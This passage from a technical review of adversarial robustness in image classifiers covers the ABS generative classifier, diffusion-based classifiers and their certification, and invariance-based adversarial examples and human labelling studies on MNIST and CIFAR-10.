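They found that L2 attacks had to make clearly visible changes to fool the adversarially trained network, but the changes made little sense as digits. Certified accuracy does not show whether later networks are better in this respect, because it counts the digits that fail without describing what the failures look like. With their own classifier, ABS, they tried to meet this part of the definition by modelling how each digit looks.

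Tests on altered digits give mixed evidence about whether robust training teaches a network to recognise digits by the shapes that people use. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as stripes and changes in brightness, that leave the digit readable. Certified training greatly improved accuracy on some corruptions and greatly reduced it on others. Both adversarially trained and certified networks failed when the brightness changed, while networks with ordinary training did better. This may be because a brighter background pushes black pixels past the thresholds that protect them from smaller changes.

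## One generative model for each digit

Analysis by synthesis (ABS), the MNIST classifier that Schott and colleagues proposed, has a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model fits the image best. Ordinary, adversarial and certified training all train a network to tell digits apart without requiring it to model what a digit looks like.

### Classifying by reconstruction

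ABS relies on Bayes' rule,

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x\mid y)$ is the probability that digit $y$ would produce the image $x$. The ten digits are about equally common, so the best answer is the digit with the highest $p(x\mid y)$. To estimate it, Schott and colleagues trained ten variational autoencoders (VAEs), each on images of one digit. The decoder trained on 3s can draw many kinds of 3 but should make a poor copy of an 8.

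The encoder that normally finds an image's code $z$ is itself a neural network, so a perturbation could make it return a bad code. ABS drops the encoder after training and searches for the best code directly. Let $G_y(z)$ be the image that digit $y$'s decoder draws from code $z$. The score of digit $y$ is

$$\ell_y(x)=\max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_y(z)-x\|_2^2-\mathrm{KL}(z)\Big]+C,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the decoder's pixel noise, the KL term penalises unusual codes, and $C$ is a constant. To classify an image, ABS does the following:

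1. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random codes and keeps the one with the highest score.
2. It improves that code with 50 gradient steps.
3. It compares the ten scores and picks the highest.

The search is feasible because each code has only eight numbers. The image being classified never passes through a network and affects the score only through a squared distance, so for any fixed code, a small perturbation can change the score only slightly.

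Several earlier defences also used generative models, but used them to clean the image before an ordinary classifier processed it. Schott and colleagues point out that this leaves the classifier as vulnerable as before.

### Confidence on images that are not digits

Softmax compares classes only with one another. If an image looks like none of the ten digits, all ten likelihoods are tiny, but one may still be thousands of times larger than the rest and receive nearly 100% confidence. ABS avoids this by adding a small offset $\eta$ to every class:

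$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c\big(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)}+\eta\big)}.$$

The scale $\alpha$ is 440 and the offset $\eta$ is 0.000039. Suppose the best class has $e^{\alpha\ell}=10^{-8}$ and the other nine have $10^{-12}$. Without the offset, the confidence in the best class would be 99.9%. With it, every class gets almost exactly 10%. The offset doesn't change which class has the highest confidence, since the same amount is added to all ten.

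The random-noise test had produced 90% confidence in both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, but ABS did not give high confidence to images unlike its training data. The comparison was fair in one respect, because Schott and colleagues fitted the same kind of offset to the other networks, and it did not help an ordinary one. However, they show the results only as pictures, without success rates.

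The formula gives another reason to believe the result. For 90% confidence, the winning class's $e^{\alpha\ell}$ must be at least 80 times $\eta$. Schott and colleagues set $\eta$ so that the median confidence on clean digits was also 90%, so an image can reach that level only by fitting one of the ten models about as well as a typical real digit does. Being far from all the training data is therefore not enough, though an unrecognisable image could still reach 90% if a decoder produces strange shapes from some ordinary-looking code.

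### Deriving the robustness bound

The squared distance in the score also allows a proof. Suppose an image lies at an L2 distance $r$ from the true digit's reconstruction and at least $d$ from anything the other digits' decoders can draw. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can increase the first distance to at most $r+\epsilon$ and reduce the second to no less than $d-\epsilon$. If the KL terms are equal, the answer cannot change while $r+\epsilon<d-\epsilon$, which means

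$$\epsilon<\frac{d-r}{2}.$$

With $r=2$ and $d=5$, the limit is 1.5, at which point both distances could be 3.5. The search can only help the true digit here, because it may find a code that fits the perturbed image better than the old one.

In general the KL terms differ. For a code $z$ and an encoder distribution of fixed width, the KL term is a constant plus $\tfrac12\|z\|_2^2$. The worst case is that the wrong digit uses the cheapest code, $z=0$, while the true digit pays for its own code $z^*$. The answer is then safe as long as

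$$(r+\epsilon)^2+\sigma^2\|z^*\|_2^2<(d-\epsilon)^2.$$

Expanding both sides cancels $\epsilon^2$ and leaves

$$\epsilon<\frac{d^2-r^2-\sigma^2\|z^*\|_2^2}{2(d+r)}.$$

If the KL penalty $\sigma^2\|z^*\|_2^2$ is 1.4 in the example, the limit falls from 1.5 to 1.4. If the right-hand side is negative, the proof gives no guarantee. The limit for an ABS classifier is the smallest of the limits for the nine wrong digits.

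The final formula printed in the paper appears to contain errors. It has $d$ where the derivation gives $d^2$, and it omits a factor of $2\sigma^2$ and a constant, so it adds a distance to a log-likelihood. The version above follows from the paper's two intermediate bounds.

Schott and colleagues report an average guaranteed L2 distance of 0.690 for ABS on the MNIST test set, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with similar clean accuracy. The strongest attacks on ABS needed a median distance of 2.3, over three times the guarantee. The guarantee is a mean and the attack distance is a median, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

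Part of the gap probably comes from pessimism in the proof. If the two reconstructions stay fixed and lie a distance $D$ apart, the boundary between them is exactly

$$\frac{d^2-r^2}{2D}$$

from the image. The bound assumes that $D$ is as large as possible, $d+r$, which happens only when the image lies on the straight line between the two reconstructions. But the image may differ from its own reconstruction mainly in details that have no bearing on the other digit, such as a rough edge. If that difference is at right angles to the line between the reconstructions, then $D=\sqrt{5^2-2^2}\approx4.58$ and the attacker needs a change of 2.29 instead of 1.5.

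The bound is also too large if the search misses the wrong digit's closest reconstruction, because $d$ is then too large. Schott and colleagues repeated the calculation with different random seeds, and the average changed by only about 0.005, so this is probably a small problem. The proof also assumes that ABS will find a good code for the true digit after an attack. An attacker who made that search fail could fool the actual classifier within the guaranteed distance. Randomised smoothing has no such gap, and it has since produced much larger guarantees, such as CEAR's.

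### Robust in two norms but not the third

The table gives results for ABS and for a binary version, which uses the same ten VAEs but first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. It also multiplies each digit's score by a factor between 0.96 and 1.06. Each cell shows percentage accuracy under the best attack for each digit, followed by the median distance to an adversarial example.

| Classifier | Clean | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels | L-infinity, 0.3 |
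|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 99.0 | 80 (2.3) | 78 (22) | 8 (0.23) |
| Binary ABS | 99.0 | 39 (1.3) | 82 (36) | 77 (0.44) |

In L2 and L0, ABS was far more robust than the adversarially trained network, whose accuracy under attack fell to 35% and 0% respectively. ABS is weak in L-infinity because it relies on squared distance, which also makes it robust in L2. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 permits an L2 change of up to 8.4, but changes of at most 2.3 are enough to make ABS misclassify half of the digits.

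As with the ordinary network, rounding helps in L-infinity and hurts in L2, so neither version is robust in all three norms. Accuracy against attacks in all three norms at once is at most 8% for ABS and 39% for binary ABS. The 39% is still the highest upper bound among the six classifiers that Schott and colleagues tested.

The developers of ABS preferred to compare median distances, since accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit can favour a defence trained for that limit. Binary ABS has a median L-infinity distance of 0.44, compared with 0.34 for the adversarially trained network, although it is 11 percentage points less accurate at a limit of 0.3. Binary ABS keeps its advantage at larger limits, but at 0.3 researchers have since proved certified networks robust on about 94% of digits.

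ABS also meets the first half of Schott and colleagues' definition of a solved MNIST, with 99.0% accuracy on clean images. They chose the length of the codes to reach that figure on the test set, so it may be slightly optimistic. The other half requires adversarial examples that make sense to people. In their pictures, the smallest L2 changes that fool ABS often turn a digit into something halfway to another digit, unlike the changes that fool the adversarially trained network. This is encouraging, but it rests on their own reading of a sample of images, which they did not ask independent viewers to label.

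### An attack built for ABS

PGD needs a gradient, and nobody can easily differentiate through 8,000 random trials and 50 search steps. Schott and colleagues therefore used transferred examples, attacks that need only the predicted class, and attacks that estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring the effect. They also designed the latent-descent attack for ABS:

1. Run the search and find the most likely wrong digit and its reconstruction of the current image.
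2. Move the image 1% of the way towards that reconstruction.
3. Repeat until ABS gives a wrong answer, then search along the line back to the original image for the smallest change that still works.

The attack uses knowledge of the defence but does not take the shortest route to the boundary. In the right-angled example above, moving straight towards the wrong digit's reconstruction reaches the boundary after a change of 2.5, compared with 2.29 for the shortest route. The shortest route runs parallel to the line from the true digit's reconstruction to the wrong digit's, so it also moves the image away from the true digit's reconstruction.

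The individual results show how much the choice of attack matters. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 1.5: latent descent | 85 | 97 |
| L2, 1.5: Boundary Attack | 83 | 91 |
| L2, 1.5: DeepFool with estimated gradients | 83 | 41 |
| L2, 1.5: all attacks combined | 80 | 39 |
| L-infinity, 0.3: transferred examples | 73 | 88 |
| L-infinity, 0.3: iterative attack with estimated gradients | 13 | 86 |
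| L-infinity, 0.3: all attacks combined | 8 | 77 |

The custom attack barely worked on binary ABS, but a standard attack with estimated gradients was very effective. On ordinary ABS, three quite different L2 attacks gave results within two percentage points of each other, which is some evidence that 80% is not wildly wrong. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the missing gradients may have given ABS an unfair advantage, and promised to release the trained model for others to attack.

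An attacker can in fact get a gradient without differentiating through the search. At the best code, a tiny change to the code no longer affects the score, so the attacker can treat the code as fixed. The gradient of the wrong digit's lead over the true one is then simply

$$\nabla_x(\ell_c-\ell_y)=\frac{G_c(z_c)-G_y(z_y)}{\sigma^2},$$

the difference between two reconstructions that ABS has already computed. This holds only if the search has converged. The estimated gradients in the original tests approximate the same quantity, but the random starts add noise to them. An attack with the exact formula would be cheap, since each step would need just one ordinary classification.

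Outside researchers Yanzhi Chen, Renjie Xie and Zhanxing Zhu later attacked ABS through its search. Their attack, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020, estimates the gradient from the search's most recent steps, and they reported that it broke ABS with much less effort than other attacks. The 80% is therefore best read as a loose upper bound. The attack does not affect the guaranteed distances, except insofar as they depend on the search.

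### Other generative classifiers and their re-evaluation

Yingzhen Li, John Bradshaw and Yash Sharma published another family of generative classifiers based on the VAE in 2019. Their defence passes an image through random encoder–decoder models, computes four loss terms for each class and adds them to get a class score. It also rejects images with an unusual pattern of scores. In the original tests, attacks on all of these components together found no adversarial examples, even with large perturbations.

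Tramèr and colleagues inspected the four terms and found that only one had much influence on the result. Attacking that term alone often succeeded. To get past the rejection step, they took a clean image of another class and perturbed the attacked image until its class scores matched those of the clean image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

This result does not transfer directly to ABS, which was not among the thirteen defences in that study. Li's defence still used encoders at test time, which ABS removes. But both evaluations had a similar weakness, since each relied on attacks that worked poorly against a complicated classifier.

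ABS's larger problem was scaling. In a preliminary trial on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean images correctly, and Schott and colleagues accepted that one VAE per class would not work well for more classes or more complex pictures. In 2020, An Ju and David Wagner extended the method with E-ABS, which they reported was more robust than both ABS and adversarial training on photographs of house numbers and traffic signs. These images vary much less than CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles.

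In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021), Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues later tested the idea with a much stronger generative model, an early form of diffusion model. Training one model per class was unstable and led to overfitting, because each model saw only a tenth of the images. They therefore trained a single network that took the class label as an extra input. To classify an image, they computed its likelihood under each of the ten labels.

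Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 95.04%, close to the 95.42% of a comparable ordinary network, but the classifier lost its robustness. PGD fooled it on all 216 images tested, both at 8/255 in L-infinity and at 0.5 in L2. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes, but the gradients matched a numerical check. The classifier also did no better than the ordinary network on blurred, foggy or otherwise corrupted photographs when the researchers excluded images corrupted by noise, which the model had learned to remove.

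Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference from MNIST. The first is that a VAE with Gaussian pixel noise compares images by L2 distance, which is a reasonable guide to whether two digits look alike but a poor one for photographs. The second is that ABS describes each digit with eight numbers, while their model's hidden representation has as many dimensions as the image. The 2020 attack paper by Chen, Xie and Zhu provides some support for the second explanation, because longer VAE codes gave higher likelihoods but lower accuracy and robustness in its MNIST experiments.

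They could also rule out the explanation that the new model was vulnerable because it had not learned what real images look like. Some earlier generative models seemed to have this flaw, since they gave the blend of two photographs a higher likelihood than either original. The new model usually gave such blends a lower likelihood, but it was still completely vulnerable.

### Diffusion classifiers

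Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, returned to the same idea with a simpler score. Their classifier adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the image and has the network predict that noise once for each class label. The label that allows the best prediction wins:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\mathbb E_{\epsilon,t}\,[w_t\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|_2^2]\big)}{\sum_{c}\exp\!\big(-\mathbb E_{\epsilon,t}\,[w_t\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|_2^2]\big)}.$$

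Here $x_t$ is the image with noise level $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network and $w_t$ is a weight. Up to a constant, the exponent is a lower bound on $\log p(x\mid y)$, so the method is related to ABS but uses one shared network instead of ten.

Chen and colleagues worked out how the classifier would perform with a perfect diffusion model and found that it kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. But their perfect model has the lowest possible loss on the training and test sets together, so it effectively compares the attacked picture with stored, correctly labelled copies of the test images, including the original. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a better diffusion model would do on new images.

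The trained version kept 35.94%. To improve on this, the robust diffusion classifier (RDC), one of the methods compared with CausalDiff, adds a step before classification. It changes the image in five steps, by no more than 8/255 per pixel, to make it more typical of the training data, as measured by the network. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, on 512 images. JEM is an earlier generative classifier that learns images and labels jointly.

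| Method | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90 | 8.20 | 26.37 | 0.05 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| Purification, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
| RDC (purification, then the diffusion classifier) | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |

Most of RDC's L-infinity robustness comes from the purification step, since an ordinary classifier that uses the same step does almost as well. Classifying with the generative model instead adds four points against L-infinity attacks and seven against L2 attacks. RDC's 75.67% has a margin of error of nearly four points, so it is not clearly better than the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench.

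The purification is also the hardest part to attack properly. Exact gradients through it require second derivatives and a lot of memory, so Chen and colleagues used BPDA, which treats the purification as if it returned its input unchanged. They could compare BPDA with exact gradients only by cutting the purification from five steps to one. Accuracy under the two attacks was then 69.92% and 69.53%, so BPDA was a good substitute in that test. It may be a worse substitute over five steps because the approximation error can build up.

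Two other results suggest caution. Estimating each purification step from a single random noise level greatly increased measured robustness, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the extra randomness. Extra randomness is also a common way to weaken an attack, although they found that repeated gradients were very similar, so randomness alone probably doesn't explain the score. StAdv, which bends the image, did not fool the diffusion classifier on any additional image out of 512, which more likely means that the attack didn't work properly than that the defence is perfect.

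The RDC paper shows how large such errors can be. Its attack on DiffPure, an earlier diffusion defence, used exact gradients and a better step size, and lowered accuracy from a claimed 71.29% to 44.53%. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a purification paper, cites several studies that found AutoAttack too weak against diffusion defences because of obfuscated gradients. PGD with gradients averaged over the defence's randomness works better. No outside group seems to have published an attack of this kind on RDC.

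### A proof for diffusion classifiers, and its cost

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, tried to prove that diffusion classifiers are robust. The random noise in the score makes a diffusion classifier's output change smoothly with the image. This guarantees that sufficiently small changes to the image won't alter the predicted class, without any modification to the classifier. The guarantee is weak, though. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed L2 distance cannot exceed 0.39, and it averaged 0.156.

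Randomised smoothing gives larger distances, but it needs a classifier that works on noisy copies of the image. Their best method handles each copy as follows:

1. It denoises the copy once, without a class label.
2. It adds more noise to the copy and denoises the result once for each possible label.
3. It picks the label whose result is closest to the unlabelled one, averaged over many noise levels.

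The vote over many copies then works as in ordinary smoothing. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy was 82.2% at an L2 radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5, 54.5% at 0.75 and 38.2% at 1.0. The best earlier method reached 76.6% at 0.25, even with extra training data. Clean accuracy was 91.2% at the noise level used for the first three results. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy at 0.25 was 46.3%, compared with 37.5% for the best competing method.

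These certificates show that a generative classifier can be robust on photographs, which the 2021 results had put in doubt. They do not confirm RDC's 75.67%, because they cover a different classifier and much smaller changes. An L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 guarantees robustness to L-infinity changes of only up to about 2.3/255 per pixel.

The best CIFAR-10 results took about a billion network evaluations per image, about 1,700 times as many as SWEEN, a smoothed ensemble of six networks. Chen and colleagues had already cut the computation greatly by using the same noisy copies for every label, which cancels much of the random error in the comparison. For ImageNet, they also ruled out most of the thousand classes quickly and compared only the rest carefully.

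Other generative approaches still depend on adversarial training or scale poorly. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) adds adversarial training to a JEM-style joint model and reports better robustness than standard adversarial training, but it still needs too much compute for large datasets. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) avoids adversarial training by fitting a classifier to a diffusion model's internal features, so it does not use Bayes' rule or compare ten digit models.

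Another approach uses the generative model only to train the classifier. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's synthetic images and internal features to improve adversarial training of an ordinary network, which then classifies at normal speed. According to the paper, the competitive models on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training. Generative classifiers have exceeded ABS's 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but none has yet combined this higher accuracy with well-tested robustness at the usual L-infinity budget and a practical running time.

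## MNIST attacks that a pixel budget does not cover

A certificate guarantees that a network assigns the same label to every image within the budget. This is right only if the correct label is also the same for all of them. If a perturbation within the budget turns a 3 into what people would call a 5, a network that still labels it "3" is wrong, but the usual robustness score counts that label as correct.

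Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, built such images for MNIST and called them invariance-based adversarial examples. The same five researchers extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). If $\mathcal O(x)$ is the label that people give an image and $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer, an invariance example satisfies

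$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)=\mathcal O(x),\qquad \mathcal O(x+\delta)\neq\mathcal O(x),\qquad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

People must also see a different digit in the altered image, and not just a smudge.

### Why a constant answer must be wrong

Suppose a classifier gives one answer throughout a ball of radius $\epsilon$ that contains images of both class A and class B. It then misclassifies the images of at least one of those classes.

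In a simplified version of an example from Tramèr's group, each image consists of two numbers. The first is 0.5 in class A and −0.5 in class B, and its sign defines the class. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the class in 95% of the dataset, but only because of how the data was collected. With an L-infinity budget of 0.6, an attacker can move the first number from 0.5 to −0.1, which changes the image's true class from A to B.

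| Classifier reads | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.6 | Notices the change of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 100% | 0% | yes |
| Second number | 95% | 95% | no |

The classifier that is always right has a certified accuracy of zero because its answer changes when the class does. The other classifier scores 95% because it relies on a feature that is unrelated to the class and that the attacker can't reverse within the budget.

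Tramèr and colleagues argue that MNIST contains features of this second kind. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts an 8 fairly well in this dataset and is hard to alter at a budget of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. MNIST digits are all centred and straightened, so the dataset contains few images that would expose the mistake of relying on such a feature.

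### Changing the digit within the budget

The attacks do not use the classifier under test. To change as few pixels as possible, the L0 attack works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all training images of other digits. Rotate these by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to six pixels, and shear and resize them.
2. Find the altered training image closest to the test digit. In one example, it is a 3.
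3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
4. Try changing different subsets of the clusters, and use a generative model to judge which results look like the new digit.

On average, the last step halved the number of changed pixels, and successful images differed from the original in 25.9 of the 784 pixels. The simpler L-infinity attack blends the test digit with an aligned image of another digit and changes each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

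Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. They all gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The table shows how often people saw a different digit in the altered images.

| Attack | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | – |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 2020 paper says that an attack succeeded if at least 70% of viewers agreed on the new digit. But by that rule, Jacobsen and colleagues had counted only 48 successes for the L0 attack and 14 for the L-infinity attack at 0.3. The higher figures of 55 and 21 probably include every image for which the new digit got the most votes.

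### How often the models disagreed with people

The next table covers only the automated images in which people saw a new digit. It gives the percentage of these images for which each model chose the same new digit as people did.

| Model | L0 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| ABS | 58 | 14 | 18 |
| Binary ABS | 47 | 0 | 8 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
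| Adversarially trained, L2 | 27 | 5 | 19 |

All the defended models did worse than the undefended one, but the figures for 0.3 come from only 21 images. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. The one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images and none of the L-infinity images, so it was no better than ABS.

A second experiment is more convincing because it varies only the training budget. Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained networks of the same design at L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the budget rose, the networks became more robust in the usual sense but agreed less with people on the invariance images.

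They also tested a certified network from Huan Zhang and colleagues, with a proved accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On all 100 automated images at that budget, it gave the original label for 96% and agreed with people on 63%. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is still valid, because it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same.

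Neither paper tested a network certified at 0.3, but a minimum error can be calculated from certified accuracy. If a share $c$ of digits have a certificate and a share $q$ can become another digit within the budget, at least $c+q-1$ are in both groups. For each of these, the network must misclassify some image within the budget. At 0.4, this gives $0.87+0.88-1=75\%$. At 0.3, the best certified accuracy is 93.95%, so the minimum is about 20% if $q$ is 26%, the count from the hand-made images, and about 8% if $q$ is 14%, the stricter count from the automated ones. These are rough estimates from small samples. But once a budget is large enough to change some digits, each further point of certified accuracy can add a point to this minimum, so higher certified accuracy can mean worse agreement with people.

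The label people give the altered image may be the wrong standard here. Even at a budget of 0.4, rounding the pixels restores the original digit almost exactly. If the classifier's job is to recover what someone wrote before an attacker tampered with it, "3" is the right answer. Jacobsen and colleagues treat this rounding as a fault, because it makes a classifier ignore a grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 for any human reader. Which view is right depends on what the classifier is used for and can't be decided from the MNIST test set alone.

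### Smaller budgets and separate budgets

The conflict disappears if the budget is too small to change any digit. Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest class-changing perturbation of an image $x$ with label $y$ as

$$\epsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\|:\ \mathcal O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\},$$

where $\bot$ means that people see no digit at all. A classifier that is constant within a smaller distance than $\epsilon^*(x)$ makes no error of this kind. On MNIST, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 is probably small enough for almost every digit, since even hand editing at 0.3 changed only about a quarter of them. The certified accuracy of 98.52% at 0.1 is therefore largely safe from the objection.

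A defender could also give each image its own budget, just below $\epsilon^*(x)$. This would suit the data better, because Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others. But finding $\epsilon^*(x)$ means asking people about many altered versions of each image. A distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this, but it is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by comparing it with one stored example of each digit and choosing the nearest.

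Training at a small budget can also affect a network's behaviour beyond that budget. A network adversarially trained at a budget of 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, yet at 0.3 and above it still failed more often than an undefended network to notice that an image had become a different digit. A small budget therefore makes the robustness score consistent with people's labels, but it does not guarantee that the trained network's predictions will be.

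The 2020 paper tried to reduce the side effect by training on digits that an attacker had first rotated and shifted slightly. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often, but networks trained with large pixel budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the invariance images themselves in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the invariance images, the correct label is the one people gave.

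| Training | Clean | PGD, 0.3 | Invariance images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, then invariance images | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both at once | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training on both kinds of attack at once gave the best compromise, averaging 75.0% accuracy on an equal mixture of the two, compared with 73.4% for adversarial training alone. That margin is small, and each test used only about 100 images. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network on 500 invariance images, its clean accuracy was 95.0% with labels from ten people but fell to 7.9% with labels assigned by the algorithm.

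### Fifteen corruptions

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) tests classifiers on 15 corruptions of the MNIST test set, none of them optimised against a classifier. They include noise, blur, fog, a stripe of inverted pixels, and small rotations and shifts. Certified networks had mixed results on them. Most of these corruptions exceed any usual pixel budget. For example, shifting a digit by two pixels turns some black pixels white, which is an L-infinity change of 1, but the digit stays the same.

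The benchmark measures average behaviour. Each corruption has one fixed strength and isn't adjusted to find the version that a particular network handles worst. Mu and Gilmer chose corruptions and strengths that exposed weaknesses in convolutional networks, so the benchmark isn't a neutral sample of everyday conditions. They checked by eye that the digits stayed readable.

| Accuracy in per cent | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | ABS |
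|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Brightness | 97.3 | 44.6 | 98.1 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 65.2 | 52.1 |
| Impulse noise | 95.2 | 57.5 | 97.1 |
| Stripe | 91.5 | 62.5 | 24.4 |
| Rotation | 93.7 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| Shift | 56.3 | 53.8 | 50.2 |
| Edges only | 67.2 | 79.8 | 62.8 |
| Average of all 15 | 90.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 |

(The published averages are slightly higher, at 91.21%, 80.06% and 82.46%, because they include the unaltered digits.)

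Two other adversarially trained networks had published averages of 78.86% and 81.14%. Mu and Gilmer attribute the poor results to the thresholds that such networks learn. These thresholds would also explain why rotation, which leaves the background black, does the networks little harm. The adversarially trained networks had different architectures from the ordinary one, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports severe drops for adversarially trained networks on the same benchmark, while networks trained on random noise did better than an ordinary one.

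Training a network on the same corruption it will be tested on almost removes the problem, with average accuracy of 99.15%. But when Mu and Gilmer trained on all but one of a larger set of 31 corruptions, average accuracy on the one left out rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

Recent MNIST-C scores are not always comparable. *RECAP* (2026) uses the name for its own set of 15 corruptions at five strengths, adapted from a benchmark for photographs.

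### Rotations, shifts and changes of style

Worst-case accuracy on shifted or rotated digits can be far below the average. Suppose a network is right 95% of the time at each of 20 positions, and its errors at different positions are independent. An attacker who can choose the position can then fool it on $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$ of digits. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

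Tramèr and colleagues ran a worst-case test on the networks they had trained with rotations and shifts. They tried every allowed combination of rotation and shift on each digit and followed each with 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy fell as the pixel budget grew. They regard the drop at large budgets as desirable, since a network that passed the test would have to give the original label to images in which people see another digit.

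To change a digit's style, an attacker needs a model of how digits vary. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, use an autoencoder with separate codes for properties such as stroke thickness, much like the one in FM-Defense. The attacker encodes a 7, changes its thickness code and decodes the result, which a classifier may then read as a 1. The attack looks for the smallest code change that causes an error, so it tests worst-case behaviour, but only along the properties the autoencoder has learned. The paper's definition requires the altered image to be similar to the original by a numerical measure. That does not guarantee that people still see a 7, since a very thick or thin one could be ambiguous.

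In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) measure average accuracy by adding random noise to an image's code, and worst-case robustness by using gradients to search for the worst noise of a given likelihood. On three image classification tasks, robustness to the worst noise correlated with a classifier's clean accuracy but not with its robustness to pixel perturbations. However, the smallest code changes that fooled pixel-robust classifiers altered the image more visibly than those that fooled other classifiers.

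*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the digits coloured backgrounds. As ordinary classifiers train on the original digits, their accuracy on the coloured ones falls. This test also measures average behaviour.

### Newer comparisons with people

Recent human studies on digits have mostly examined ordinary networks. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to generate natural-looking digits near classifiers' decision boundaries, for example by steering one network towards "3" and another towards "7". They collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people on 19,943 images. People disagreed noticeably on more than half of the images. For about 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

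The networks' decision boundaries therefore lie partly where people also hesitate, but the networks' confidence is a poor guide to which images are ambiguous. For one network, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08. Fine-tuning on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary MNIST. This suggests that human labels can correct a network's behaviour near class boundaries, but Wei and colleagues did not test whether such a network withstands attacks.

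Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had 480 people relabel images from MNIST and from a set of ambiguous digits, each of which a variational autoencoder had blended from two different digits. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The most popular label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the ambiguous ones. Like Rauter's results, this is a reason not to let an algorithm decide what digit an altered image shows.

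No human study seems to have tested the latest certified MNIST networks, and the closest recent evidence comes from larger images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and Sipper (2026) used four adversarially robust ImageNet classifiers to generate 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. They then asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each image. On images generated from pairs that did not include it, each classifier predicted people's choices better than chance but less well than the majority of other people did. The same was true of 17 further models from RobustBench.

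### Is MNIST still a useful test?

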